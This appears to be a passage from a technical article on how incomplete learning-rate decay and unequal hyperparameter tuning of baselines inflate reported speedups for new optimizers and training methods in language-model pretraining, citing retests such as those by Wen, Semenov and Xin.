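A baseline can complete its schedule and still finish at too high a learning rate. In the same experiment by Bergsma and colleagues, the best run with linear decay to 10% ended at a loss of 2.591, compared with 2.571 for the best run with decay to zero. That 0.8% difference converts to a speedup of 1.16, which is more than the roughly 1.1 that Wen and colleagues measured for the best optimizers at 1.2 billion parameters. A team that copies an old baseline recipe with decay to 10%, but lets its own method decay to zero, can report a gain of this size even if its method is no better.

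The paper's headline figure is much larger, a compute saving of 60%, or a 2.5-fold speedup. The 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter with decay to zero than after 200 with decay to 10%. Two factors help explain why the saving is so large.

The baseline's curve is nearly flat in this range. By the refitted law, going from 80 to 200 tokens per parameter lowers this model's loss by only about 0.07 nats, so a modest improvement in loss corresponds to a large amount of training. The runs also shared one peak learning rate, which Bergsma and colleagues had chosen on a small model with decay to 10%, at about 20 tokens per parameter. With longer training, the best peak rate falls for decay to 10% but hardly changes for decay to zero. On a 111-million-parameter model at 200 tokens per parameter, the advantage of decay to zero was 2.8% at the shared rate but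 1.6% when each schedule had its best rate. The 60% is thus a fair estimate of what a developer would save by changing only the schedule, but the saving would probably be smaller against a baseline with a retuned learning rate.

Decay to zero doesn't always work better. At 2 tokens per parameter it did worse at every peak learning rate, and the 610-million-parameter model began to benefit at around 4. It also did worse at first in NanoGPT, a widely used training program, where runs became unstable at learning rates above the default. After Bergsma and colleagues switched to higher numerical precision, they could raise the rate, and decay to zero did better. A team that tests schedules on very short runs or at a low learning rate may well reject the better one.

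The evidence from benchmarks is weaker. Bergsma and colleagues report the same average score, 43.5%, for decay to zero at 80 tokens per parameter and decay to 10% at 200, which agrees with the losses. Hägele and colleagues also found lower loss when the cosine schedule went to zero, but their 1-billion-parameter model averaged 45.88 over eight benchmarks with decay to zero and 46.26 with decay to 10%. They suspect that the model stopped improving too early. The difference could also be due to chance, since they cut the large benchmarks to 1,000 questions each.

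### Averaged weights and new data

Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints cancels some of the bouncing, much as a lower learning rate does. Bergsma and colleagues point out that AdamW's weights are already a weighted average of past updates. When the learning rate is high, the latest updates make up most of that average, and decay spreads it more evenly across earlier ones.

On the 210-million-parameter model, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging weights improved the constant-rate run considerably but didn't match a real cooldown. If researchers average the new method's weights and leave the baseline undecayed, they credit the method with part of the benefit of a cooldown. The same error can occur with optimizers designed to work without a learning-rate schedule. Hägele and colleagues tested one that did very well with the right momentum settings, but a run with a cooldown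 matched or beat it. Comparing it only with a constant-rate baseline would have made it look like a large improvement.

Some developers average models from several separate cooldowns, and the extra training this requires is easy to overlook. Dremov and colleagues ran four cooldowns of 6,600 steps from a checkpoint at step 26,400, each on different text, and averaged the resulting models. The average beat the individual models but took 52,800 steps in total, 60% more than any one of them. A single run of 52,800 steps on the same text did better than all the averages they tested.

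Changing the training text at the start of the cooldown causes a different problem. Hägele and colleagues mention this practice, which the developers of Llama 3 used to judge dataset quality. The loss drops during the cooldown anyway, so a single curve can't show how much of the drop comes from the text and how much from the learning rate. If a new architecture gets carefully chosen mathematics and code in the last fifth of training while the baseline continues with ordinary web text, the measured gain combines the effects of the architecture and the text. Both models need the same text in the same phase. If the new text is part of the claim, the baseline needs one run with it and one without.

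When a model sees a text during training also matters. Dremov and colleagues tested finished models on the batches they had been trained on. The models did best on batches from fairly late in the run, but not on the last ones, which they had seen at a learning rate near zero. Bergsma and colleagues conclude that saving the best text for the end may be a mistake when the rate decays to zero. Two runs on identical text can therefore benefit from it differently if their learning-rate schedules differ.

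### One long run with several cooldowns

Researchers understandably use unfinished baselines because finished ones take a lot of compute. With a cosine schedule, every training length needs its own run from scratch. With a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, researchers avoid most of that compute by training each model once at a constant rate, saving checkpoints, and starting a separate cooldown from each checkpoint they need.

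Hägele and colleagues tested this on models with 33 to 360 million parameters, each at three training lengths between roughly 10 and 30 tokens per parameter. They reached nearly the same final losses as separate cosine runs with about half the compute.

They also estimated how much compute the Chinchilla study would have used this way, assuming training lengths of 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. A separate run for each length would take 70 tokens per parameter in total. With cooldowns over the last 10% of each length, the shared constant-rate run takes 22.5 and the four cooldowns add 7. The total of 29.5 is 42% of the original, in line with their estimate of 2.36 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 5.59 × 10^23.

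The saving is especially useful for speedup claims, because the conversion needs the baseline's final loss at several training lengths. With one long run and a few short branches, every point on the baseline's curve can come from a finished model. The curve will be slightly higher than one produced with the best possible schedule. Bergsma and colleagues found that linear decay to zero beat the best WSD run by 0.84% at 80 tokens per parameter. This difference matters little if the baseline and the new method both use WSD, with the learning rate tuned for each.

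### The "No Train No Gain" experiments

In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues applied the fixed-budget rule to six methods intended to speed up training. They found comparisons with intermediate checkpoints in several of the original papers, including those on layer stacking, layer dropping, selective backprop and Sophia.

They trained two older kinds of language model: a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, and T5-Base, which learns to restore missing stretches of text. Each method got 6, 12 or 24 hours of reference system time, and the learning rate reached its minimum exactly when the time ran out. They tuned each method's own settings by its training loss and repeated the runs with three seeds.

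The methods fall into three groups:

- Layer stacking and layer dropping make steps cheaper. Here, stacking doubles the model's depth twice, while dropping skips randomly chosen layers, more of them as training goes on.
- Selective backprop and RHO loss choose what to train on. Where selective backprop simply favours a high loss, RHO loss prefers examples on which the model does much worse than a reference model trained beforehand, which should screen out text that is merely garbled.
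- Lion and Sophia replace AdamW. An automated search over possible update rules produced Lion, while Sophia uses estimates of the loss's curvature.

The table gives average scores after further training on each benchmark. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and SNI tests whether a model can follow written instructions.

| Method | BERT on GLUE, 6 hours | BERT on GLUE, 24 hours | T5 on SNI, 6 hours | T5 on SNI, 24 hours |
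|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.1 | 78.3 | 34.2 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.6 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 77.9 | not tested | not tested |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 77.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Lion | 62.0 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 73.9 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 |

At 24 hours, no method clearly beat the baseline. Layer stacking's lead of 1.1 points on GLUE is no larger than the standard deviation of the baseline's three runs. Layer stacking did help at shorter budgets. T5 scored 38.9 after 6 hours of layer stacking and 38.3 after 12 hours of baseline training, a speedup of about 2 that had disappeared by 24 hours. Stacking also had lower training loss at the shorter budgets, but the gap had almost closed by 24 hours.

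Extra work per step doesn't fully explain the failures. Kaddour and colleagues repeated a 12-hour BERT experiment without counting the time the selection methods spent choosing examples. RHO loss then reached a validation loss of 2.19, against 2.21 for the baseline, but scored lower on GLUE. Selective backprop ended at 2.23. Sophia showed no speedup even when the time spent estimating curvature wasn't counted.

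In the original paper, layer dropping helped by protecting against overfitting, as the model went through a small dataset 186 times. When Kaddour and colleagues recreated that much repetition, the baseline began to memorise its training text, and layer dropping kept the validation loss from rising. This protection is of little use to a model that sees each text once.

The study changed several things at once, including the schedule, the unit for measuring compute and the data, so it doesn't show how much of each original gain came from using a baseline that hadn't finished its learning-rate decay. Its results for Lion and Sophia also seem unreliable. Both optimizers were unstable at the numerical precision first used for BERT, and Lion's 6-hour GLUE score varied by 13.7 points between seeds. Poor settings may partly explain this.

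Later work has confirmed the main point about schedules on the kind of model now commonly used. Hägele and colleagues showed again that a cosine schedule has to match the training length, and Bergsma and colleagues measured how much incomplete decay hurts models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues' retest didn't confirm Sophia's original claim either, but some newer optimizers kept a real gain, so the 2023 results are no reason to dismiss every new method. Those results also don't settle how layer stacking would perform in a large run, since the longest training budget was one day on a single GPU.

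### The dispute over Kaplan's scaling law

Schedule length also contributed to a dispute over how to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens. The 2020 scaling law by Jared Kaplan and others implied that most extra compute should go into a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should grow 5.5-fold and the number of training tokens only 1.8-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same compute.

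Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one cosine schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and read off losses along the way. Those intermediate losses were higher than shorter runs would have reached with schedules matched to their length, so training on less text looked worse than it was. The argument is correct about the losses, and for two years it was the standard explanation of the disagreement.

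Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested it with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's setup on models with 5 to 901 million parameters and corrected one thing at a time. At each stage they fitted the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as C^a, where C is compute. Kaplan's team got a raw value of 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 after correcting for batch size. The Chinchilla value is 0.5.

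| Setup, with each correction added to those above it | Exponent a on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 |
| Count the arithmetic of the model's output layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 |

The output layer makes up a large share of a small model, so leaving it out understated the compute by about 90% for the smallest models and 10% for the largest. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every size, so some small models reached their best training length before warmup ended. With half a million tokens in each batch, the small models got only a few hundred updates, which was probably too few.

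Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03. The last row of the table reproduces the Chinchilla exponent with no decay. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* independently found, with much smaller models, that a constant learning rate is enough to reproduce it.

The likely reason is that Kaplan's runs were all unfinished to almost the same degree. At the budgets Porian and colleagues studied, the best training length never exceeded 10 billion tokens. By then, a cosine schedule of 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. An error that raises every loss by a similar amount barely changes the ranking of model sizes.

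Unfinished decay affects a measured speedup much more, because a speedup depends on the losses themselves. Porian and colleagues found that decay lowered the loss substantially, so a baseline curve made of undecayed losses is too high everywhere. The error also grows with compute, because they found that larger budgets benefited more from decay. Such a curve may still give roughly the right model size for a budget, but a speedup measured against it isn't trustworthy.

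### Checking a published loss plot

Much of this is visible in a paper's main figure and its list of settings.

- Find the point where the paper measures the speedup and check whether the baseline's schedule ends there. If the baseline's curve continues to the right of that point, the paper is probably using an intermediate checkpoint.
- Look at the ends of the curves. A WSD run should show a sharp drop over its last tenth or fifth, and a straight, gently sloping end means that the cooldown is missing. Cosine and linear schedules spread the drop over much of the run, so for those only the stated schedule length can settle the matter.
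- Compare the unit on the horizontal axis with the unit that drives the schedule. If the axis shows hours and the learning rate decays by steps, a method with faster steps will finish first and meet an unfinished baseline.
- Look up the final learning rate for both sides, along with any mention of averaged weights or "EMA", an exponential moving average. One side may have had a fuller decay than the other.
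- Check whether the training text changes when the loss starts to drop, and whether it changes for both methods.
- Compare the claimed gap with the effect of the schedule. At 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, a missing cooldown was worth 0.14 to 0.2 nats and a decay that stopped at 10% was worth 0.02. A smaller gap than these is no evidence of a speedup if the schedules differ in the same way.

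Anyone who can rerun the baseline can also check whether its peak learning rate is too low. Bergsma and colleagues suggest training the baseline twice, decaying the learning rate to 10% of its peak in one run and to zero in the other. If a model with more than 100 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, doesn't gain roughly 1% from decay to zero, its peak learning rate is probably too low.

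## Tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method

A baseline that finishes its schedule can still look weak if it ran with poor hyperparameters. Many papers try to avoid this by training both methods with the same settings, but this can favour either method because each has its own best settings. Wen and colleagues published hyperparameter sweeps for a 130-million-parameter model, including these final losses for AdamW and Lion, a proposed replacement for AdamW. A loss above 7 means training failed.

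| Peak learning rate | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | not tested | 3.549 |
| 0.002 | not tested | 3.552 |
| 0.004 | 3.550 | 7.806 |
| 0.008 | 3.529 | 7.828 |
| 0.016 | 3.538 | not tested |

AdamW does best at a learning rate of 0.008, where Lion fails. If a paper ran both at 0.002, Lion would probably have the lower loss, because AdamW's loss had already risen to 3.550 when its rate was lowered to 0.004. With each at its own best rate, AdamW leads by 0.02 nats. The best coefficient for weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, was also different, at about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

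Near the best value of a hyperparameter, loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it, measured in doublings. The gap at a shared setting is therefore about

measured gap = true gap + k_b × d_b² − k_n × d_n²

Here d_b and d_n are the distances from the shared setting to the best values for the baseline and the new method, and k_b and k_n describe how sharply each method's loss rises away from its best value. Suppose two methods are equally good, k is 0.01 nats for both, and the shared setting is ideal for the new method but two doublings away from the baseline's best value. The baseline's loss is then 0.04 nats higher than the new method's. For the 520-million-parameter model in the earlier examples, that difference converts to an apparent speedup of 1.3, even though the methods are equally good. The tuning gap is the part of a reported gain that disappears once the baseline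 is tuned as carefully as the new method.

The formula can favour either method, but in practice the shared setting is usually closer to the new method's optimum. Researchers run a new method many times while developing it and keep the settings that work. They then run the baseline at those settings, or at settings copied from an older paper. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) warned that people may choose better hyperparameters for the methods they know well or would like to see win.

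### Warnings from earlier benchmarks

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, showed that published rankings could depend on which hyperparameters the researchers had tuned. Some optimizers contain others as special cases. For example, Adam divides each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradient size plus a constant, ε, that is usually small. If ε is very large, the divisor is almost the same for every parameter, and Adam behaves like the older momentum method. A fully tuned Adam therefore can't do worse than momentum.

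Wilson and others found in 2017 that Adam performed worse than simpler methods at image recognition. Choi and colleagues reproduced that result by tuning only the initial learning rate, as Wilson's group had. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error. Across four tasks, the best ε varied by ten orders of magnitude, although most papers leave it at its default of 10^-8.

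Even after both optimizers were carefully tuned, Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target on a language modelling task, a speedup of about 1.7 times.

Choi and colleagues also explain that giving two optimizers the same search range isn't fair, because hyperparameters with the same name can have different best values or even different units. They chose a separate range for each optimizer and checked that no best value lay at the edge of its range, since a better one might then lie just outside.

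*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) compared fifteen optimizers on eight problems, with four learning-rate schedules and four tuning budgets of 1 to 75 runs. Across 53,760 training runs, no optimizer consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one. None of the eight problems involved a transformer, the architecture of modern language models, so the study is better evidence about tuning than about which optimizer to use.

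*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the AlgoPerf benchmark, gives a similar example involving a single setting. NadamW, a close variant of AdamW, performed best when the search included β1, which controls how quickly the optimizer forgets old gradients. With β1 fixed at its default, NadamW and AdamW performed about the same.

### How Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers

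Wen and colleagues ran the most thorough retest for language models. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters at 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. A full grid over eight hyperparameters would have taken too many runs, so they tuned in three phases.

They began with coordinate descent, changing one hyperparameter at a time and trying every value on a grid. For each optimizer, they started from settings close to those in its original paper. They kept a change if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated the process until no change met that threshold. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length: the three smaller models at 1 times the Chinchilla ratio, and the smallest also at 2, 4 and 8 times.

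The search for AdamW on the 300-million-parameter model went as follows:

| Change | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Starting settings | 3.298 |
| Warmup of 2,000 steps instead of 1,000 | 3.282 |
| Batch of 128 sequences instead of 256 | 3.263 |
| Looser limit on gradient size | 3.263 |

The starting settings look sensible, and their learning rate was already the best on the grid. Still, the two useful changes gave AdamW a speedup of about 1.2, estimated from the slope of its loss curve. Muon reached a loss of 3.224 in the same setting, a speedup of about 1.3 over the tuned AdamW and about 1.6 over AdamW with the starting settings.

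The search needs several passes because the settings interact. In a later check, Wen and colleagues combined the smaller batch with the shorter warmup, and training failed. A search that tried batch sizes first would have rejected the smaller, better batch size, and would find it only by testing batch sizes again after lengthening the warmup. Even repeated passes only rule out improvements from changing one setting, so changing several at once might still help.

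In the next phase they re-tuned only the scaling-sensitive hyperparameters, meaning those for which no single value stayed within 0.0064 nats of the best loss in all six combinations. AdamW had four (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size), while Muon had only the learning rate. They did this re-tuning on the 300- and 520-million-parameter models at 2, 4 and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio.

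For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, they predicted the best settings instead of searching for them. They fitted each sensitive hyperparameter h to the twelve results from smaller runs with

h(N, D) = αN^(-A) D^(-B) + β

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and α, A, B and β are fitted. As a test, they ran a full sweep for AdamW at this size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 nats of the best loss.

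### Speedups after tuning

The training recipe published with GPT-3 uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that tuning this learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. The papers on Sophia, MARS and Cautious AdamW all used the GPT-3 recipe for their baselines, and all claimed a twofold speedup.

After tuning, the largest speedup was 1.4x. Matrix-based optimizers such as Muon did best. On models up to 520 million parameters, their speedups were about 1.3x, while optimizers that treat each parameter separately averaged below 1.2x.

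The next table gives the published losses for AdamW and Muon. The speedups come from fitting the one-variable scaling law to AdamW's losses at each model size.

| Parameters | AdamW and Muon at 1 times Chinchilla | Speedup | AdamW and Muon at 8 times Chinchilla | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.529 and 3.464 | 1.4 | 3.262 and 3.240 | 1.4 |
| 300 million | 3.264 and 3.224 | 1.3 | 3.043 and 3.032 | 1.2 |
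| 520 million | 3.110 and 3.073 | 1.3 | 2.913 and 2.900 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.905 and 2.886 | 1.2 | 2.752 and 2.748 | 1.1 |

Muon's advantage falls with size, but the last figure is uncertain. It comes from a gap of 0.004 nats between two runs with predicted settings, and errors in those predictions can shift the loss by about 0.003 nats. An error of that size in favour of either optimizer would put the speedup anywhere between 1.0 and 1.2. The speedups are also measured in tokens rather than time, so a speedup of 1.1 would save no time if the method made each step take 10% longer.

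Wen and colleagues extrapolate further and predict that Muon will end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 1 times the Chinchilla ratio. The predicted difference is about 0.002 nats, which is less than the typical error of either fitted law. The fits also have different loss floors, 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon, which should be the same. The prediction is therefore too weak to show that Muon does worse at that size, but it is a reason to test larger models.

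Small errors in tuning were enough to change the ranking. On the 520-million-parameter model at 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, Soap reached a loss of 2.899 and MARS 2.906. Doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value raised its loss to 2.906, the same as MARS's. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, an online log of the same experiments, points out that training looked stable throughout. Nothing in the loss curve would therefore have revealed the mistake.

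Tuning by the loss partway through a run is also risky. Across the optimizers in the log, weight decay raised the loss before the learning rate fell but lowered it by the end, so a researcher who picked the weight decay from early losses would choose too little. Tuning therefore needs finished runs, as does the final comparison, where rankings can flip as the learning rate falls.

### Sophia and the baselines it influenced

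Sophia's developers did tune AdamW's peak learning rate, but they settled on a value below 0.0006. Wen and colleagues traced this low value partly to the data loader, which assembles text into batches. The loader didn't fully shuffle the text, so each machine processed related examples together. Related examples cancel less of each other's noise, which is probably why high learning rates became unstable. With complete shuffling, AdamW could use a much higher rate. The older and lower-quality training text may also have contributed to the low value.

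In the retest with full shuffling, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models below 500 million parameters. It did worse than AdamW at the smallest budgets and slightly better as the model or the dataset grew. This is a more convincing test of Sophia than the numerically unstable runs by Kaddour and colleagues.

The original procedure in this example was largely correct. A learning-rate sweep finds the best rate for the code it runs on, including any faults in that code. Anyone who copies that rate into a program with better shuffling gets an under-tuned baseline, even if the sweep was careful.

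Wen and colleagues compared their set-up with those of other papers and found several differences that could explain the larger claims:

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Original comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MARS, Cautious AdamW | 2 | An AdamW baseline similar to Sophia's |
| Muon, as tested by the developers of Kimi | 2 | AdamW learning rates of 0.0008 to 0.0009, and some runs with incomplete decay |
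| SPlus | 2 | A constant learning rate |
| Swan, Dion | 2 and 3 | Training shorter than 1 times Chinchilla |
| Soap | 1.4 | A separate hyperparameter sweep for the baseline |

Soap's claim held up best, with a speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 in the retest on the 300- and 520-million-parameter models. The first version of the MARS paper had already reported that AdamW improved significantly at a learning rate of 0.003.

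These explanations are less certain than the result of the learning-rate experiment on the GPT-3 recipe. That experiment changed only the learning rate, while the retest differed from each original paper in its data, model, batch size and code as well as its tuning. The retest shows that the larger claims don't hold against this AdamW baseline, but not how much each of these differences contributed to each discrepancy.

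### A benchmark that ranks Muon lower

Careful teams can still disagree about which optimizer is best. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models of 124 to 720 million parameters, using roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. At the largest size, AdEMAMix and MARS reached clearly lower losses than every other optimizer they tested, including Muon. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS uses the change between successive gradients to reduce noise. Wen and colleagues, who didn't test AdEMAMix, found Muon well ahead of MARS on models of up to 520 million parameters.

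Wen and colleagues think batch size explains much of the difference. The other team did most of its tuning on batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, which should favour optimizers that average out the noise.

That explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. Semenov and colleagues report that MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved greatly as they grew. It came second on the 720-million-parameter model, where each batch held a million tokens. If small batches had favoured MARS, its rank should have fallen there.

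The range of learning rates is a more plausible cause. Wen and colleagues generally found the best rates for their 520-million-parameter model between 0.004 and 0.008. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 for their largest model, partly carrying these rates over from smaller ones. In their sweep on a 124-million-parameter model, they tried nothing above 0.002, and both Soap and an improved version of Muon did best at that limit. The real optima for these two methods may therefore be higher. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the edges of each range. But AdamW did best below 0.002 in the same sweep, far below the 0.008 in Wen and colleagues' study, so the two set-ups must differ in more than the effort spent on tuning.

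Semenov and colleagues usually tuned on short runs and kept the settings for longer ones. They tested this by re-tuning at eight times the length. Most learning rates carried over, but some averaging settings didn't. AdamW did better with a β2 of 0.999, which averages squared gradients over many more steps than the common 0.95. AdEMAMix lost its lead to Soap in long runs with its old setting, but regained it when its slow average covered more steps.

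Default settings in widely used training code can also change which optimizer comes out ahead. Semenov and colleagues repeated part of the original Soap comparison with a 583-million-parameter model. The code behind that comparison used little weight decay, decayed the learning rate only to 10% of its peak and added an extra penalty to the loss. Soap looked better than AdamW under those defaults, but after the team corrected them, AdamW was better at the compute-optimal length. The two benchmarks therefore give conflicting results for Soap as well as Muon.

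Semenov and colleagues got worse results for Sophia than Wen and colleagues did. With small batches, training on the 124-million-parameter model diverged soon after 2.1 billion tokens, even at a learning rate of 0.0003. With larger batches, it diverged beyond 16.8 billion tokens. Semenov and colleagues doubt that a programming error was responsible, since Sophia trained a larger model without diverging.

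A third benchmark, *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), tested optimizers on models that generate data by gradually removing noise. On two of the four tasks, no alternative beat an equally well-tuned AdamW, and on another the gains were tiny. On the fourth, a language task, Muon still lowered perplexity by six to seven points. The models had at most 137 million parameters.

These benchmarks don't support a single ranking of optimizers. A developer choosing between Muon and AdEMAMix should test both at the intended batch size, trying increasing learning rates until the loss starts to rise again. The Swiss developers of Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, chose AdEMAMix based on Semenov and colleagues' small-model results.

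### How much of one gain was a tuning gap

Most retests compare whole optimizers. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) instead measured the tuning gap for one small modification of Muon, which makes the mechanism easier to follow.

At each step, ordinary weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the current learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. The modification, scaled weight decay, also multiplies λ by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak. Both versions shrink the weights equally at the peak, but as the rate falls, the scaled version shrinks them less than the ordinary version. Over a run with Xin's cosine schedule, it applies about 73% as much decay as ordinary weight decay.

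The two versions therefore mean different things by the same λ. Xin first ran both with the learning rate and weight decay that a published rule recommended. On a model with 1.9 million active parameters, the scaled version was better by 0.035 bits per byte, equivalent to a speedup of 1.52. (The models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.)

The recommended decay was too strong for both versions, but especially for the baseline. The baseline, ordinary decay, did best at 0.19 times the recommended product of learning rate and weight decay, and the new method, scaled decay, did best at 0.27 times. The shared setting was thus 2.4 doublings above the baseline's optimum and 1.9 above the new method's. These distances differ by only half a doubling, but their squares are 5.7 and 3.6.

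Xin then tuned the learning rate and the product together for each version, and trained both at their best settings with four seeds. The loss gap fell to 0.0026 bits per byte and the speedup to 1.03. Unequal tuning thus accounted for about 93% of the original loss gap. The badly tuned baseline had inflated the compute speedup from 1.03 to 1.52, a factor of nearly 1.5.

Scaled decay kept a real but tiny advantage. It was better with all four seeds, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap was 0.0018 to 0.0034 bits per byte, or a speedup of about 1.02 to 1.04 by the same conversion. Xin had set 0.002 in advance as the smallest gap of practical importance, and the interval includes smaller values.

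At two larger sizes, Xin tuned only the product and kept the recommended learning rate. Applying this simpler analysis at the smallest size gives a gap of 0.0036 instead of 0.0026.

| Active parameters | Gap at the shared setting, bits per byte | Gap after tuning | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

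The surviving share doubles over an eightfold range of model sizes, but about half of that increase comes from the shrinking gap at the shared setting. That gap shrinks because the recommended decay suits the larger models better. The change in the gap does not measure the value of scaled decay, so the third column is a better guide to that value than the fourth.

The growth in the third column is only 0.0015 bits per byte, and the evidence for it is weak. The two larger sizes have only one seed per setting, and at the smallest size the gap had a standard deviation of about 0.0007 across seeds. At 15 million parameters, the fitted optima for both versions lay outside the range Xin tested. Tuning the learning rate as well lowered the smallest model's gap by 0.001, and a similar correction at the largest size would remove much of the apparent growth.

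The experiment is good evidence that a shared setting can create most of a reported gain. But even its largest model has only 94 million parameters in total, far fewer than any commercial language model, so the results are a poor guide to how much scaled weight decay would save in a large run.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the schedule. With warmup-stable-decay instead of cosine, the best product for scaled decay was 0.29 times the best product for ordinary decay. A shared setting above both optima would then favour the baseline. Xin has no explanation for this reversal.

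### The cost of tuning

Tuning every baseline at the largest scale takes too much compute, as researchers often object, but they can do most of the tuning on small models. Twenty runs of a 130-million-parameter model at 1 times the Chinchilla ratio take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 3% of the compute for a single run with 1.2 billion parameters at 8 times the ratio.

A good search also doesn't need hundreds of runs. Choi and colleagues found in retrospect that fewer than 20 trials would often have given similar results, once they had chosen a sensible search range. Schmidt and colleagues found diminishing returns from larger tuning budgets. Xin completed all 81 runs on one Nvidia T4, an inexpensive older GPU.

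If the budget allows only one sweep, the learning rate is usually the best choice, because it alone made a difference of up to a factor of 2 in the GPT-3 recipe. For a method that changes weight decay, the product of learning rate and weight decay matters more. In Xin's experiment, tuning only this product removed about 90% of the original gap, and also tuning the learning rate removed just 3% more.

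*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, has a longer list of settings for AdamW. Besides the learning rate and weight decay, it includes the warmup, decay schedule, both averaging constants, gradient clipping, batch size, numerical precision and which parameters are exempt from weight decay. It also recommends comparable tuning budgets for all optimizers. Equal numbers of runs are a reasonable minimum, although a method with more sensitive settings needs more runs to get equally close to its optimum.

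Settings carried over from small models are usually somewhat off, and the claimed gain has to be larger than the error this causes. When Xin predicted the best decay for the largest model from the two smaller ones, the predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. Using them raised the baseline's loss by 0.0014 bits per byte and the new method's by 0.0020, compared with a gap of 0.0051 between the two methods when both were tuned. A team that can't tune at the final size can still use predicted settings to support a claimed efficiency gain of 1.5x, but probably not one of 1.05x.

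### Robustness to poor settings

Another objection, which is correct, is that comparing only fully tuned methods hides the real advantage of a method that works well without tuning. Schmidt and colleagues included a budget of one run at default settings for this reason. Someone who will train a single model and has no money for a hyperparameter search may sensibly prefer an optimizer that performs slightly worse when fully tuned but works well at most settings.

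But one comparison at a shared setting doesn't measure robustness. The GPT-3 learning rate was far too low for AdamW, and a result at that rate doesn't show how AdamW behaves at other imperfect settings. A proper test moves each method away from its own optimum by the same factors, such as half and double the best learning rate, and compares how much the loss rises. Semenov and colleagues ran a related test over learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.002. MARS performed consistently across the range, while Lion diverged at the top of it. This consistency is useful evidence for MARS whether or not it has the lowest loss when tuned.

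An older optimizer can be less sensitive to tuning than a newer one. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that on AlgoPerf, Muon gained much more than the older NadamW from having its settings tuned for each task instead of using one setting for all tasks. Comparing the two only when fully tuned would hide this advantage of NadamW. A paper can report both ease of tuning and performance after tuning, as long as it doesn't present easier tuning as a speedup over a well-tuned baseline.

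### When the new method is under-tuned

Tuning the baseline more carefully than the new method can cause the opposite error, understating the new method's gain. People who run a benchmark usually know AdamW well and may have little experience with the optimizers they are testing against it. *Navigating LLM Valley* notes that giving a new optimizer AdamW's hyperparameters can put the new optimizer at a disadvantage.

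Muon's original version applied no weight decay to the weight matrices, which hold most of a model's parameters. Semenov and colleagues compared it with a later version, D-Muon, that applies weight decay everywhere. D-Muon was much better at all three model sizes they tested, and the original became less competitive as models grew. Testing only the original would have made the method look weaker than it is. Kron, another matrix-based optimizer, needed a weight decay of about 0.5 to beat AdamW in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, so a test at the usual 0.1 would not have shown its advantage.

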